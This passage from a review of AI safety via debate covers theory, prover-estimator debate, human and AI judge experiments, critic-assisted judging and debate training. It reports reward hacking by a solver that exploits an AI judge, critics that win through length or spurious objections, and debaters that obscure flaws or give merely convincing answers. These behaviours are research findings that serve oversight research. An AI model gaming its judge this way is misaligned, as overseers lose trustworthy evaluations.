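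The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It also lets the theorist choose a judge that suits the problem, so it doesn't show that any particular person is a good enough judge. Irving and colleagues conclude that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve. They leave open whether people are above it.

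### How much of the transcript the judge has to read

A debate can be too long to read even if each statement is simple. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how many bits of the transcript and the original input a judge must inspect, which they call the debate query complexity.

Their main method is cross-examination. One debater writes out the result of every step in a calculation. The opponent points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that step, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a calculation of *m* steps, this takes at most

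log₂ *m* + 3

bits. A million steps therefore require about 23 bits, and a trillion require about 43. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that any problem an efficient debate can settle needs only a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. They estimate about 20 for an input of a million bits. That is close to the minimum, because a judge needs at least log₂ *n* bits if the answer depends on the whole input.

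These results measure how much the judge reads, not how hard the material is to understand. Unlike a bit in a circuit, which has an unambiguous meaning, a sentence in a legal argument may depend on everything before it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume all-powerful debaters. They leave open what happens when the debaters are realistic, when the judge is a language model, or when the judge has to decide questions of human values.

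### Prover-estimator debate

Real debaters may face an obfuscated argument, in which they know some step is false but can't find it. An earlier proposal, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), lets an honest debater win with limited computing power. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which gives up much of the advantage of narrowing the dispute.

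Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the narrowing but change what each side has to find:

1. The estimator says how likely the main claim is to be true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
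5. They split that subclaim in the same way, and continue until a person can judge what is left.

In each round, the prover gains if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it predicts the wrong direction.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into five subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator judges the main claim false and assigns each subclaim an 80 percent chance of being true. These estimates are consistent because one of the five subclaims must be false. If the prover bets that 80 percent is too low for one of them, it gains 20 points with probability 80 percent and loses 80 points with probability 20 percent. Its average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw no longer helps it.

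An honest prover can still lose if its argument is too delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being changed. The argument is ρ-stable if

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

They give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. By contrast, one wrong step overturns an argument whose 20 steps must all hold. If that step is equally likely to be any of the 20, ε is 5 percent, so ρ is 20.

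The method rejects true claims if the prover can support them only with unstable arguments. This protects the judge from false claims but rules out many long chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims in Lean and using debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original definition of stability that affected the main theorem.

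The guarantee concerns rewards averaged over many debates, so it doesn't ensure that the judge gets each debate right. It also depends on whether training finds the strategies that the theory describes. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou) describes the first experiment to train language models with this protocol and reports misaligned incentives despite rewards carefully matched to the theory.

### People and AI models as judges of factual debates

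Carro and colleagues tested debate with 507 people in five experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about science and technology. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Each person chose a statement, read an exchange between AI systems, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. In consultancy, a single copy of the model argued for one statement.

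| Judges | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who later held a group discussion | Debate | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| People who later held a discussion with two AI models | Debate | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
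| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 percent is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit. The group started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so even people who guessed again at random would have improved. After debate, 53 of 92 people answered correctly, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy, and chance could explain that difference.

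In the three groups that read a debate and then answered the same question, average accuracy rose from about 48 to 58 percent. Another group answered a related question after the debate and got 58.4 percent right, which was not significantly better than chance. Together, these results suggest that debate helped people modestly.

After a debate, people's more confident answers were also more likely to be right. In the first two groups combined, answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for all answers. But only 27.6 percent of answers were given with that much confidence.

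Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B showed statistically significant changes, and these went in opposite directions. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start with a true or false belief about each topic. Debate then significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not the other three commercial models or any of the small open ones.

Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger AI models probably had many of the facts already, while people had more to learn. Earlier experiments fit this explanation, since debate worked best when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge. If so, the benefit to people is weak evidence about whether debate helps judges who have all the facts but can't see how they fit together.

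### When a critic helps a weaker AI judge

Elasky and colleagues gave their judges the whole problem. One AI system proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

The score in the last column averages how well the judge identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

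| Stronger model | Judge | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

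The gain for the Qwen3.5-122B pairing was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, but still statistically significant. The last two changes were not.

A judge didn't need to be able to solve the problems to benefit from a critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, yet the critic helped it greatly. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the three successful pairings: the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic had no clear advantage, and once it had spoken, the judge checked far less and instead summarised the critic's opinion as testimony.

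Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough by itself. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June rewrite that adds mathematics problems, describes the condition more simply, as a threshold of ability the judge must exceed.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later replies made no measurable difference. A single criticism may be enough for a judge who can check a specific objection.

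### Training with debate

Those experiments used debate to judge answers from already-trained models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it during reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash learned both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

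Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding a critic raised the solver's peak accuracy slightly, and its accuracy then stayed at that level.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the known answers | 77.3% |

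Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the AI judge alone and training on the known answers. Staying at peak performance matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver reply to the critic helped when they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. With this third turn, the weakened judge led to almost the same accuracy as the stronger judge with two turns. Extra turns may therefore be useful mainly to judges who can't work out the answer themselves.

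The researchers limited the critic to 150 words because, in early trials without a limit, it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The researchers expect debaters to exploit judges unless the rules prevent it. But a short limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle mistake, and a judge at a lower stage might need a longer explanation than most judges would.

Kenton and colleagues compare their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems. A solver can improve even with such a critic, as long as its right answers still win more often than its wrong ones. But the judge's verdict on any single answer is then unreliable.

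In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when trained to do so, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge. A debater may therefore be able to identify the right answer but not to convince the judge of it.

### Juries and shared mistakes

Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showing that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. They suggest that a varied jury could reduce this risk, unless its members share the error.

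When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate answers into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3 percent. The individuals whose answers were combined were already right 57.6 to 63.0 percent of the time, so voting added only a little. Discussion among people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before it and 62.2 percent after.

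Discussion among copies of one AI model was sometimes harmful. In groups of three, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8 percent of the time and a wrong one only 17.7 percent. In groups of different models, they gave up a correct answer 18.7 percent of the time and a wrong one 25.8 percent. The judges in the mixed groups were also assigned different personalities, so either kind of variety could explain the improvement.

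Jurors who are all at the same stage may misread an argument in the same way. Including someone from a higher stage would help only if the others listened to that person or gave that person's vote more weight. Weighting votes by confidence might not achieve this, because jurors who reduce an argument to a simpler one may be confident they understand it.

### When the deciding point is above the judge's stage

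In the theoretical results, the judge already knows how the parts fit together. The judge in the prime-counting debate knows that the counts for the two halves add up to the total. In cross-examination, everyone knows how each step depends on its inputs, and in prover-estimator debate, everyone starts with the rule for combining the subclaims. A judge at a lower stage may lack the rule that coordinates the parts, and the guarantees don't cover that case.

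A judge can sometimes settle a dispute about concepts they don't understand. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of mathematics. Both debaters agree that free functors are the left adjoints of forgetful functors, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still work out from the agreed claims that it is. But Irving and colleagues warn that people often reason with concepts they can't reduce to such rules, and that a debater may be unable to convince a judge that an unfamiliar way of reasoning is sound.

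In the case of Anna and the bus driver's blackouts, suppose one system argues that she should report Ben because people rely on each other, and the other argues that her promise came first. They agree on all the facts, so the debate quickly narrows to which rule should combine the two considerations. If that rule is above the judge's stage, the judge can't decide the one point left in dispute.

An opponent might still expose the judge's misunderstanding. If the judge mistakes the principle about reliance for the simpler one about preventing harm, the second system can bring up Ben's plan to join a rival company. The first must then explain why its principle doesn't require Anna to reveal the plan, and the judge can see the difference. But if the misreading helps the first system win, that system has no reason to correct it, and the second may have no reason to either if it has no better objection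 to the original principle.

The lower-stage answer may also be easier to defend. "She promised first" is short and familiar, while the principle about reliance takes longer to explain. Suppose the judge sides with the promise in 60 percent of debates. Training would then reward the systems for giving that answer, so eventually both may give it. The judge would see no disagreement, and the systems would have learned to give the most convincing answer at the judge's stage.

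The experiments on stage preference suggest the opposite risk, that a system might win by making a bad principle sound advanced. The 2026 experiments can't show which problem would be more common, because they varied judges' knowledge and capability but not their stage. A judge who lacks a fact, such as whether the United States banned supersonic flights, can still understand both answers.

### An experiment that would vary stage

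To test debate across a stage gap, researchers need questions with known answers, and judges who have all the relevant facts. The stain-removal puzzles that Commons and colleagues used to test hierarchical complexity would be a good starting point. For example, a judge could learn that exactly two of four ingredients, A to D, affect a stain, and then see these results:

- A removes it.
- B removes it.
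- A and C together remove it.
- C and D together do not.
- A, B and C together do not.

Two debaters disagree about whether A, B and D together will remove the stain. The first says they will, because A and B each work, and blames C for the last failure. The second says they won't, because A still worked with C, so C can't be to blame, and A and B must cancel each other out. The second debater is right, since A and B are the only pair whose cancelling out fits all five results. Every result the first debater quotes can be true, so checking each quotation separately won't settle the dispute.

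Researchers would first use similar puzzles, without debates, to find two groups of adults with comparable education and verbal ability. One group would reliably solve puzzles at the formal order but not at the systematic order. The other would reliably solve both but not puzzles at the metasystematic order, which might involve finding one principle behind the different rules of two fabrics. Both groups would then judge debates about new puzzles from all three orders. The table shows how many orders above the judge each puzzle would be.

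| Judges | Formal puzzle | Systematic puzzle | Metasystematic puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal group | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Systematic group | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Comparing the groups on the same puzzle would help separate the effect of the gap from the puzzle's general difficulty. Researchers would first need to confirm that the metasystematic puzzles form a further step, since the evidence for that part of the scale is disputed.

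Some judges would work alone, some would question a consultant, and some would read a debate. For half the puzzles in each condition, the researchers would hide from the judges a few results that the AI systems could quote. They could then compare this gap in knowledge with the gap in developmental stage.

The simpler argument should be correct in half the debates. Otherwise, a judge who always chose the more complicated argument would seem to understand the debates. After each verdict, the judge would predict a new result without help, in a case where the two arguments imply different results. This would show whether the judge had understood the winning argument or only picked the right side.

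If debate only supplies missing facts, it should help when results are hidden from the judge but do little when the judge already has all of them. If debate helps with puzzles one order above the judge but not two, that would suggest a difference in kind, while a gradual decline in the benefit would suggest a difference in degree. If lower-stage answers are easier to defend, judges facing a gap should often be confidently wrong when the simpler argument is wrong.

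To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 65 percent accuracy, the researchers would need about 170 independent judgments in each condition. They could then train debaters with judges from each group and see whether the debaters increasingly chose the simpler answer, including when it was wrong.

Researchers could then test moral arguments by having systems debate what a principle implies instead of whether it is right. For example, two systems could debate whether the principle about reliance requires Anna to reveal that Ben is changing jobs. It does not, so the researchers could score the judge's verdict without deciding which moral principle is correct.
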